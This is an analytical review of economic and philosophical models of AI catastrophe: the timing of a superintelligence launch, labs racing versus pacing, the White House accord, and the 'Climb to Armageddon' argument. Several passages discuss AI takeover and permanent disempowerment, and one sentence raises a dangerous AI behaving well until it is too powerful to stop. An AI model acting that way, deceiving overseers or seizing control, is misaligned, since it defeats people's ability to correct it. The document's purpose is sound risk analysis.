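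Häggström's second objection is that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should have the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit similarly complained on the forum that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison fails for the decision itself, because a launch would affect everyone at once and individuals couldn't refuse it as a patient can refuse surgery.

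Both critics also fear that people will quote the conclusions without the assumptions. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

### Who gains, and what counts as failure

An average over everyone alive can hide who benefits. Bostrom's planner, like Jones's, treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. One forum critic correctly observed that, by this calculation, killing 97% of humanity would be worthwhile if it let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop.

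The benefits may also be unequal. Bostrom notes that the country or company that launches first might gain more than others, but considers this outside the paper's scope. Suppose that only a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their ordinary 40. The average after a success would be 176 years, and the threshold for launching would be 77%, by this report's calculation. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years, so no single threshold could suit both groups.

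Another forum critic argued that Bostrom compares death, ordinary life and long life, but neglects the possibility that AI, or the people who control it, would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A second reader suggested that Bostrom had deliberately left out such outcomes because they were too exotic for this paper. A third answered that fates worse than death already happen every day.

People with different ethical views would disagree even about a comfortable form of powerlessness. Suppose superintelligence has a 90% chance of taking control for good and a 10% chance of working as intended. If it takes control, it cures ageing and keeps everyone healthy for 1,400 years, but never again lets people decide anything important. Since nobody dies, this outcome adds nothing to p(doom) as Bostrom defines it, and someone who counts only years of life would see no risk and launch today.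 Growiec and Prettner, who give permanent disempowerment a value of zero, would count the same forecast as a 90% chance of doom. Someone who agreed with them and used Binder's model, with a background risk of 0.1% a year and k = 0.1, would wait 45 years.

People who care only about those now alive can also disagree, depending on how they rate a powerless life. The table shows this report's own calculation for a choice between launching now and never launching, without discounting. A year of life today is worth 1 and death is worth 0.

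| Value of a year of powerless life | Largest acceptable chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| More than 0.03 | 100% |
| 0 | 97% |
| −1 | 49% |
| −10 | 9% |

The first row covers anyone who thinks 35 years of powerless life are worth more than one year of life today. The last two rows cannot occur in Bostrom's model, which allows only positive values for quality of life.

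## Risk that builds up month by month: two models from 2026

In Bostrom's model, the danger comes at launch. But AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, and something could go wrong during those months too. Two working papers from autumn 2026 therefore model the danger as a hazard that changes as AI develops. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models competing AI companies, or labs, during a "takeoff", the period in which AI overtakes human experts. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time.

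Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard helps to explain both papers. State hazard is danger that builds up each month a capable system exists, and step hazard is danger from each advance in capability. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of state hazard, because the risk adds up for as long as people are exposed, and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of step hazard. In the simplest case, slowing down reduces neither hazard, because a slower developer still takes every step and spends more months exposed along the way. Delay then helps only if something else makes AI safer in the meantime.

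### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

The takeoff in Gan's model starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering (capability 0) and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field (capability 1). Each lab divides its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, capability research and safety research.

- Compute doubles every six months, whatever the labs do.
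- Capability rises faster when a lab spends more compute on research, but quadrupling that compute only doubles the speed. Better models also help with research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.
- Safety knowledge, S, grows by about 0.086 a month in a lab that spends 5% of its compute on safety.

The hazard at any moment is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

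where h is the state hazard of having a system at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and "speed" is the rate at which capability is rising. Both h and k increase with capability, and safety knowledge shrinks both. A year of safety research cuts the hazard by 64%, which is as fast as the quickest progress in the examples of Bostrom's basic formula. The chance of catastrophe follows from the cumulative hazard over the whole takeoff, as before.

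The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation from August 2026. "For the sake of example", the paper supposes that three companies would take 18 months to complete the takeoff at full speed, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It assumes the chance would fall to around 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan also treats these numbers as scenario inputs rather than estimates.

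Gan adds the assumptions that state and step hazard each contribute half of the danger at full speed, and that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months. Gan also treats the 40% as the result of a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff, although the AI Futures Project did not specify this. Gan repeats the main calculations with a full-speed risk of 25%.

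### When slowing down adds danger

Gan shows that slowing down always adds danger when there is no step hazard and the state hazard, before safety knowledge reduces it, is the same at every level of capability. Safety knowledge then depends only on the date, so a slower lab faces the same hazard each month as a faster one, but for more months. By this report's calculation, an invented state hazard of 5% a month at the start gives a 37% chance of catastrophe for an 18-month takeoff and 44% for a 69-month one.

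Suppose instead that all the danger lies in the final step, as in Bostrom's model, and that the chance of catastrophe is also 37% if the labs take that step after 18 months. If they took it after 69 months, the chance would fall to 0.6%, because they would have four more years of safety research to draw on.

Gan's main scenario mixes the two, so the effect of a pause depends on when it starts. The table shows this report's calculation, using Gan's formulas, for a pause in which every lab stops capability research for twelve months, continues safety research, and then resumes capability research at its previous speed.

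| Start of the pause | Chance of catastrophe during the takeoff |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Beginning of the takeoff | 40% |
| Halfway up the capability scale (month 15) | 67% |
| 80% of the way up (month 17) | 94% |

At the beginning, the state hazard is only about 0.2% a month, so a year of extra safety research adds very little risk. At 80% of the scale, the hazard is 23% a month, and the extra research would keep the labs at that level for a year. A pause of any length lowers the total risk if it begins in the first 16 months and raises it if it begins later.

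This is the opposite of the usual advice. Bostrom recommends pausing late, and the AI Futures Project also wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whenever it is done. By this report's calculation, a pause at 80% of the scale would lower the risk only if safety research were then about five times as productive. People who disagree about when to pause may therefore disagree about how much AI will speed up safety research, or about how dangerous it is just to keep a powerful system running.

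A cap on monthly risk can have a similar problem. The AI Futures Project suggests that its 40% corresponds to roughly 1% a month for each of the three companies. At that rate, the total reaches 40% after 17 months. If the cap stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the monthly limit would allow a total of 59% (this report's calculation). To hold the total at 40%, the monthly limit would have to fall as the takeoff lengthened.

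### Three racing labs and a common rule

Each lab in Gan's model chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research throughout the takeoff. It wants to avoid a catastrophe, which would destroy every lab's business, but it also wants to finish early and win a commercial prize. A lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%. Under a common rule, every lab must use the same share, chosen to be best for the labs as a group.

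| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Finishing early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The third row describes an extreme policy in which the labs almost stop capability research. They would finish within six years only because compute doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over that time. The extra time would also come early. By this report's calculation, the labs would spend about 64 of the 69 months on the first half of the capability scale and less than five on the second.

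The last row is more relevant to a rule that binds only American labs, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A year's delay lowers the risk from 75% to 47%, a large improvement that still leaves most of the risk in place.

Gan then asks how much of the gap between 75% and 5.8% is due to the contest for leadership. The other cause is that each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, because a catastrophe at one of the three labs harms them all. For a racing lab, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from reduced discounting and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. Because the lab counts only a third of the danger, it accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of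 0.0025 is enough.

The two causes multiply each other, so each one's share of the gap depends on which is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. When the full-speed risk is 25%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%.

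I would not read much into these percentages. Gan has no measurement of how much a head start helps a lab win customers, so the model sets that number to make racing labs put half of their compute into research, which is itself an assumption. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of this behaviour the other motives do not. The more useful result is that either change alone would slow the race a great deal.

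In the model, requiring more safety work without limiting speed lowers the risk, but labs respond by racing faster. If every lab has to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. If they had kept their research share at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 46% (this report's calculation), so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the risk is 4.1%.

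A single careful lab achieves much less. If one lab alone adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

### A safety threshold that moves at its own pace

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike Gan's, a firm can slow down on condition that its rival does the same. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and each can see how capable the other is. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may rise as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

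Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow at rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at a smaller rate β for each unit of its rival's. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. If both firms pace, advancing at the same rate g as the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but the hazard reduces their expected profits at rate λ. Both therefore prefer racing if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).

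A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can slow down to stay at the threshold. It then gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, which is worthwhile if λ is above (1 − g)α. The two limits divide the possibilities into three regions. The last column uses invented values of 30% a year for α, 20% for β and 0.5 for g.

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can do in equilibrium | Example |
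|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two limits | Race or pace | 5% to 15% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace | Above 15% a year |

In the middle region, both firms are usually better off if they both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. If the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and the same limits apply. Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms then have less to gain by going beyond the threshold. If g were 0.8 in the example, the limits would fall to 2% and 6%.

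So a technology with a lower hazard can lead to more disasters. If the hazard is 4% a year, two firms that race for ever face a 33% chance of disaster within ten years, and disaster is certain eventually. Two firms that start level at the threshold can pace for ever without any danger, even when the hazard is 16% a year. A forecaster who looked only at the hazard would wrongly judge the second case more dangerous.

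### Pausing too late

If a firm pauses after passing the threshold, its existing system remains hazardous until safety catches up. Suppose the leading firm is a year of racing past the threshold and safety advances at half the speed at which the firm was racing. The pause then has to last two years. If the hazard stays at 10% a year, the chance of disaster during the pause is 18%, by this report's calculation. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, being twice as far ahead doubles both the length of the pause and the average hazard, so the cumulative hazard is four times as high.

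If safety is too far behind, the firms would rather not pause at all. With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15% a year, two evenly matched firms in the example would rather race forever than wait more than about 3.2 years for safety to catch up (again this report's calculation). A leader with a large enough head start on safety may also keep racing. So even where always racing is not an equilibrium, pacing depends on where the firms start.

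### Hidden capabilities

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models in secret and reveal them only when they deploy them, after a fixed lag. Profits and danger also begin at deployment. A firm can then promise to pace, race secretly for the length of the lag, and build a lead that its rival cannot undo, even though the rival starts racing once it finds out.

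If the hazard is below the lower limit, the firms never pace, and if it is above the upper limit, they can pace however long the lag. Between the limits, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. For the example with a discount rate of 15%, this report calculates that the longest lag that allows pacing is one year at a hazard of 6% and nearly six years at 10%. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, as they might be during a takeoff, the longest lags would be five weeks and seven months.

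Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on models before deployment. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, teams were often more careless when they knew each other's capabilities. Those teams chose their safety level only once, while firms that can respond to each other need to know what the others are doing.

### Why danger restrains these firms

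Tan found that making a shared disaster worse does not slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also share the disaster, but they do not always race if the hazard is high enough.

One reason is that the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the leading firm's capability. When the leader slows down, everyone is safer, at least until the rival catches up. The rival then faces the same danger and has the same reason to stop. In Tan's model, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives Tan's result if the firms are exactly level and one is certain that the other will always race, because slowing down then no longer lowers the danger.

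Another difference is that Tan makes the disaster larger, while Fudenberg and Koh make it more likely. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can lose no more than their future profits, so it makes no difference to them whether a disaster bankrupts two companies or kills everyone. High danger can therefore restrain these profit-seeking firms, but only through the probability of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they cared about losses to society.

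The labs in Gan's model also race despite a 75% risk because each commits to one research share in advance, so it can't reward another lab's restraint or punish a breach. Together, the two models suggest that voluntary restraint depends on whether companies can observe each other and react in time.

### The calls to pace and the White House accord

This question became practical in 2026. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to be developed more slowly, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support.

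The AI Futures Project describes four ways to do it. The simplest is a temporary pause. The second is to make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The third is to let companies automate AI research only with older models, such as those at least nine months old. The fourth, which the group considers best but hardest to run, is the cap on risk.

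By this report's calculation, the second option would lower the risk in Gan's scenario from 75% to about 12%, with a takeoff of 33 months. The AI Futures Project expects the published safety research to advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. In that case, the risk would be about 19% and the takeoff would last 28 months. Both results require every lab to comply and assume that safety research responds to extra compute as Gan supposes, which nobody has measured. Both risks are still far lower than the 47% that results from a year's delay with safety research kept at 5% of compute.

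The government and companies agreed to something much weaker. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

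Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much by speeding up. Writing the same commitments into law would not change this. The audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work, but Gan's model does not represent how effective audits are. They could also help if they let rivals verify each other's progress, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend. But the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it does little to shorten the lag their argument depends on.

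### The case for going faster

Economists have also argued that faster progress can make humanity safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a hazard that depends only on the current level of technology. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain however fast progress is. If it eventually falls, humanity has to pass through a dangerous period, and faster progress shortens it. Suppose the dangerous technologies carry a hazard of 1% a year and the world needs 50 years to move beyond them. The chance of catastrophe is then 39%, or 22% if progress is twice as fast (this report's example).

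Stopping doesn't help in this model, because a permanent halt leaves people with the current hazard forever. Wealth strengthens the argument because, as in Jones's model, richer people will give up more consumption for safety. The hazard may then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has done in some countries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample. Suppose safety improves over time regardless of technology, and more advanced technology is always more dangerous. Let the hazard be (1 + t)^k/(1 + t)², where the numerator is technology and the denominator is safety. By this report's calculation, the chance of surviving forever is 37% if technology stands still (k = 0), 14% if it grows slowly (k = 0.5) and zero if k is 1 or more.

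In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold moves at a fixed speed. In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge grows by a fixed amount each month unless labs spend a larger share of their compute on it. The argument for faster progress becomes stronger if better AI greatly speeds up safety research, while the argument for pacing becomes stronger if safety depends mainly on people, laws and institutions that need time.

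Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also applies to speeding up all technologies together. It does not imply that people should speed up AI while the means of controlling it progress at the same pace as before.

Step hazard further weakens the case for speed. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing them all sooner doesn't change the total step hazard. If hurrying makes each step riskier, faster progress increases it. In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can have an upper limit when hurrying is dangerous, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is an argument against stopping for ever, but it is compatible with slowing down for a while.

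### If the disaster is smaller, or the danger lasts longer

Both models include only one kind of disaster, which ruins every firm. They leave out failures that ruin one lab but spare its rivals, and failures that all the firms survive.

For Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of a partial loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that each disaster destroys half of both firms' remaining profits, after which they carry on as before and may suffer another. The firms then behave as if disasters were total but half as frequent. This is the equivalent probability from the first section, applied to a hazard. In the example, a hazard of 8% a year allows the firms to pace when disasters are total. When each disaster destroys only half, 8% counts as 4%, which is below the lower limit, and permanent pacing is no longer possible. If they race for ever, they lose on average a third of what their profits would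 otherwise have been after ten years, while firms that pace lose nothing to disasters. As in the 2013 race model, a milder disaster can do more harm in total. (These calculations are this report's own.)

In Gan's model, an assumption about the end of the takeoff matters even more. Gan counts danger only until AI surpasses human scientists in every field, on the grounds that such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors. The state hazard for racing labs therefore drops from about 60% a month just before that point to zero just after it.

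Suppose instead that capability stops rising at that point, but the state hazard remains and shrinks only as fast as safety knowledge grows. By this report's calculation, the chance that racing labs eventually cause a catastrophe rises from 75% to more than 99.9%, and under the common rule it rises from 5.8% to about 14%. The 75% figure therefore assumes that someone gains control of the technology at the end of the takeoff, and gaining that control is much of what the labs would still have to achieve.

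## Safety that only delays failure: the "Climb to Armageddon" argument

Lowering a constant hazard only postpones a catastrophe, though most people would still prefer a later one to an earlier one. But AI systems are becoming more powerful, so a later failure may also be worse. Three philosophers have argued that some safety work does harm for this reason.

### Postponing a failure and preventing one

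Suppose the hazard of failure is a constant 1% a year. Halving it cuts the chance of failure within a century from 63% to 39% and doubles the average wait to 200 years. Now suppose the hazard starts at 0.5 a year and decays at a rate of 0.25 a year. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.5/0.25, or 2, so the chance of ever failing is 86%. Halving the starting hazard lowers that chance to 63%. The figures in the table are this report's own.

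| | Failure within 10 years | Failure within 100 years | Failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 1% a year | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| The same, halved | 4.9% | 39% | 100% |
| Hazard of 0.5 a year that decays | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| The same, with half the starting hazard | 60% | 63% | 63% |

People have a chance of permanent safety only under the decaying hazard. Over ten years, however, halving the constant hazard looks like the greater success, because it removes almost half of the risk.

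In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) gives a reason to expect that much of today's safety work can only postpone catastrophe. He argues that people can reduce the risk of extinction in this century and perhaps the next few, but have little control over the risk a thousand centuries from now. If every century carries the same risk, removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 1% or 20% per century (this report's calculation). Long-term survival requires far lower risk. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for a billion years requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century.

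### The doomed rock climber

An extra century would be a great benefit if nothing else changed. *AI safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025, *Philosophical Studies*) considers what happens if the danger grows in the meantime. It begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip, which would let her climb higher before she falls. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, and a fall from much higher would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

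Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure will happen. "Failure" means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The expected harm is greater if AI is more powerful when it first fails.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI can be expected to reach before its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

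It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion few people will accept. They exempt ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterile instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

A simple model, which is this report's own, shows how a lower hazard can increase the expected damage. Let the hazard be a constant λ, and let the damage that a failure would do start at 1 and grow at rate g. The probability density of a failure at time t is λe^(−λt), and the damage at that time is e^(gt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all time gives

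expected damage = λ/(λ − g)

as long as λ is greater than g. With g at 0.2, cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.3 lengthens the average wait from 2 years to 3.3 and raises the expected damage from 1.67 to 3. If λ falls to 0.2 or less, the expected damage is infinite, because the damage grows at least as fast as the chance of surviving that long shrinks.

This safety measure lowers the chance of failure within five years from 92% to 78%, so it would look like a success in a five-year forecast. It would make no difference to a forecast without a deadline, because failure is certain with or without it.

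### Can safety improve faster than the danger grows?

An optimist rejects the premise that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait means a more powerful system when the next one comes. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. In the model, if the hazard decays at rate k, the expected damage is finite only when k is greater than g, which a positive chance of never failing doesn't guarantee.

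"Climb to Armageddon" argues that safety is unlikely to keep up, partly because of "bottlenecking". Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a power switch, and there is a practical limit to how reliable these can be. The paper also describes a "perfection barrier", meaning that each further gain in precision is harder to achieve than the last, whereas doing damage requires no precision. For example, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.

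People might use increasingly powerful AI to improve safety. But Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this first happened, the greater the disaster would be. They call this equilibrium fluctuation.

Bottlenecking is a good reason to think the hazard will never reach zero. But even if the hazard stayed at 0.01% a year forever, the average wait for a failure would be 10,000 years. The dartboard analogy is less convincing, because some protective measures, such as disconnecting a data centre, need little precision, and some attacks, such as engineering a virus, need a lot.

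Fluctuations make failure certain only if they remain dangerous enough. Suppose danger has a 10% chance of getting ahead of safety in the first decade. If that chance stays the same every decade, it is certain to happen eventually. If the chance halves each decade, the total probability is only about 19%, by this report's calculation.

The published debate has centred on a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories* (2025), which Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein. It describes four ways in which humanity might survive:

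- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

If each of these has an even chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that humanity is destroyed is about 6%. This is consistent with the climbing argument, because a disaster that kills 10,000 people could be almost certain even if humanity's destruction is unlikely. But we can't infer much about the chance of humanity's destruction from the near-certainty of the smaller disaster.

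In *Defending Alignment*, the philosopher Rory Svarc (2025) objects that the companion paper doesn't even establish that powerful AI will come into destructive conflict with people, since countries also have conflicting goals and don't inevitably destroy each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that countries of comparable strength deter each other, but people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that their arguments are meant to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail. They also consider a period of a few thousand years. A hazard of 0.1% a year gives a 95% chance of failure over 3,000 years, but only 9.5% over one century. Someone could therefore accept their long-run pessimism and still expect safety measures to protect everyone now alive.

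### How bad a later failure would be

The premise that later failures are worse cannot hold forever if extinction is the worst possible outcome. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that harm has such a limit, because an AI might enslave and torture people instead of killing them. If there is a limit, they say, the argument applies until systems are powerful enough that a failure might reach it.

This report's model supports that answer. Suppose the damage a failure would do stops growing after 23 years, when it reaches 100 times today's level. With this limit, the expected damage is 2.8 instead of 3 at a hazard of 0.3, and 19 instead of infinity at a hazard of 0.1. A lower hazard still means more expected damage, but once the damage reaches its limit, further delay doesn't increase it. The argument is therefore weakest for people who believe AI could already kill everyone, and strongest for those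 who think today's failures would be mild and later ones terrible.

Another way to reject the premise is to argue that failures can be made less harmful, as a net would make a climber's fall less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues accept that ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antivirals, can be valuable. But they think that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and that undoing damage is often harder than avoiding it, just as stopping a ripple in a pond takes much more precision than throwing in the rock that made it.

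Mitigation could also do harm by delaying failures, which gives the damage more time to grow. In the example above, a measure that cut the hazard from 0.5 to 0.3 would have to reduce the damage from each failure by at least 44% to leave people no worse off. Cappelen and colleagues add that mitigation can do harm even if the average date of failure stays the same, by making very early and very late failures more likely. At 20% growth, a failure in year 10 does 7.4 times as much damage as one today. If the failure is instead equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the expected damage rises to 11.4 times that of a failure today (this report's calculation).

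These are reasons to check how a mitigation measure affects the timing of failure, but they don't count against mitigation in general. A vaccine stockpile, for example, has no obvious effect on when an AI system fails. Cappelen and colleagues themselves accept that it might be a great idea to fix handles to the rock face, which would make falls rarer and less severe.

### Counting more than the first failure

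The argument ranks actions by the expected harm from the *first* failure. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which this is clearly a mistake. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

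They reply that the sequence of AI disasters is less certain than this. The destruction of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. By this report's calculation, that warning would have to raise the town's chance of escaping by 6.7 percentage points to outweigh the 2,000 deaths in the village. They also suggest that saving people along the way could make the worst disaster happen sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more investment. Both effects are possible, but they have to be estimated, because the size of the first failure is not enough to determine the total harm.

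The total should also include the benefits of AI before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues consider these benefits too speculative to rely on, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a deadly virus. But their second premise is about how good or bad the world will be overall, so it depends on a judgement about benefits too.

By this report's calculation, postponing a certain failure by a year is worthwhile if that year's benefits exceed the growth in damage. If a failure now would kill 10,000 people and the damage grows by 20% a year, AI would have to save the equivalent of about 2,000 lives that year to justify the delay, which is a small number for a technology that helps doctors and drug researchers. The required benefit rises as systems become more dangerous. About 62 million people die each year, and even an AI that prevented all of those deaths would not justify further delay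 once a failure would kill more than about 310 million people, assuming the damage still grows by 20% a year and only deaths count.

Impatience makes delay more attractive. At a discount rate of 3% a year, damage that grows by 20% a year has the same effect on the decision as undiscounted damage that grows by 17%.

People may also learn from a failure they survive. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make a single climb worse, they make every later climb worse too, and that lessons face the same bottlenecks as other safety measures. They admit having no decisive reply to someone who expects a severe first failure to end AI development permanently.

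The companion paper takes up this possibility and proposes using accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, agree that preventing accidents could make the public complacent. But they argue that preventing small accidents also teaches people how to prevent large ones, without their having to suffer a failure first. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of an uncertain future benefit. A dangerous AI might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, in which case no useful accident would happen beforehand.

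Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing accidents that people would ordinarily be expected to prevent. They want more effort to go into turning accidents that do happen into effective policy. This proposal is reasonable but much more modest than refusing to give the climber chalk.

### Stopping the climb

The premise that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails is plausible for some safety work. Sterri and Skjelbred point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, and it arguably made language models useful enough to sell. *Quotes*, a forum comment that collects recent warnings about such side effects, expresses doubt that anyone can weigh them against the benefits precisely enough to tell whether a safety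 project helps overall.

Other safety measures slow development. Expected damage in this report's model depends only on the ratio of the growth rate of damage, g, to the hazard rate, λ. A measure that cuts the hazard by 40% therefore leaves expected damage unchanged if it also slows the growth in damage by 40%, and reduces it if the slowdown is greater. The slowdown, which is a reason to neglect safety in race models, is therefore an advantage in this model.

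Critics have pointed out that the argument doesn't apply to proposals to halt AI development, which some of the people most worried about extinction want. A halt keeps the climber where she is, so the damage from a fall doesn't grow, and the expected damage is 1 whatever the hazard. Cappelen and colleagues don't dispute this, and they list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

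A pause also helps in this model, because the inevitable failure may happen during it, while systems are still fairly weak. At a hazard of 0.3 a year, the chance of that happening in a five-year pause is 78%, which cuts the expected damage from 3 to 1.4. Advocates of a pause usually hope instead that safety knowledge gained in that time will keep protecting later models, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes. If so, the hazard after the pause is lower, and the failure may never happen.

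### When delay is worth having

This example uses the earlier hazard, which starts at 0.5 a year and decays at 0.25, and the damage from a failure again grows at 0.2. The table compares two ways of making AI safer. One halves the initial hazard, and the other doubles its decay rate. Expected damage counts a future without failure as zero, and all the figures are this report's own.

| | Failure within two years | Failure ever | Expected damage |
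|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety | 54% | 86% | 2.23 |
| Half the starting hazard | 33% | 63% | 2.25 |
| Hazard decays twice as fast | 47% | 63% | 0.93 |

Halving the starting hazard prevents many failures, but it postpones others until they are more destructive, and the two effects almost cancel out. Faster decay lowers the hazard less in the first two years and much more later, when a failure would be worst.

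Someone who knew only the chance of failure within two years would choose to halve the starting hazard, while someone who knew only the chance of ever failing would see no difference between the measures. To choose correctly, they would need to know how fast the hazard falls compared with how fast the damage grows. If the damage grew at 0.1 instead of 0.2, halving the starting hazard would cut the expected damage from 1.15 to 0.93, so delaying failure would then be worthwhile.

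## Failures that can be survived: models with learning and reversal

In the climbing argument, the value of a safety measure depends on the damage from the first failure. But people who survive a failure can find out what went wrong and may be able to withdraw the system that caused it. Two economic models include both possibilities, and in each the best speed depends on much more than the chance of failure.

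### Adopting a technology that may prove harmful

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI when nobody knows whether it will prove harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology, with quality Q_O, or adopt a new one, with quality Q_N, which improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology has many harmful uses, which come to light at a random time, at a rate of λ per year. They call this the disaster.

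After the disaster, a sector that uses the new technology suffers damage of δQ_N a year. The damage in each sector therefore grows with the technology's capabilities, and total damage also grows with the number of sectors that have adopted it. Going back to the old technology would now be better, but each sector has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Schools, for example, may be unable to give up language models even if these turn out to harm learning.

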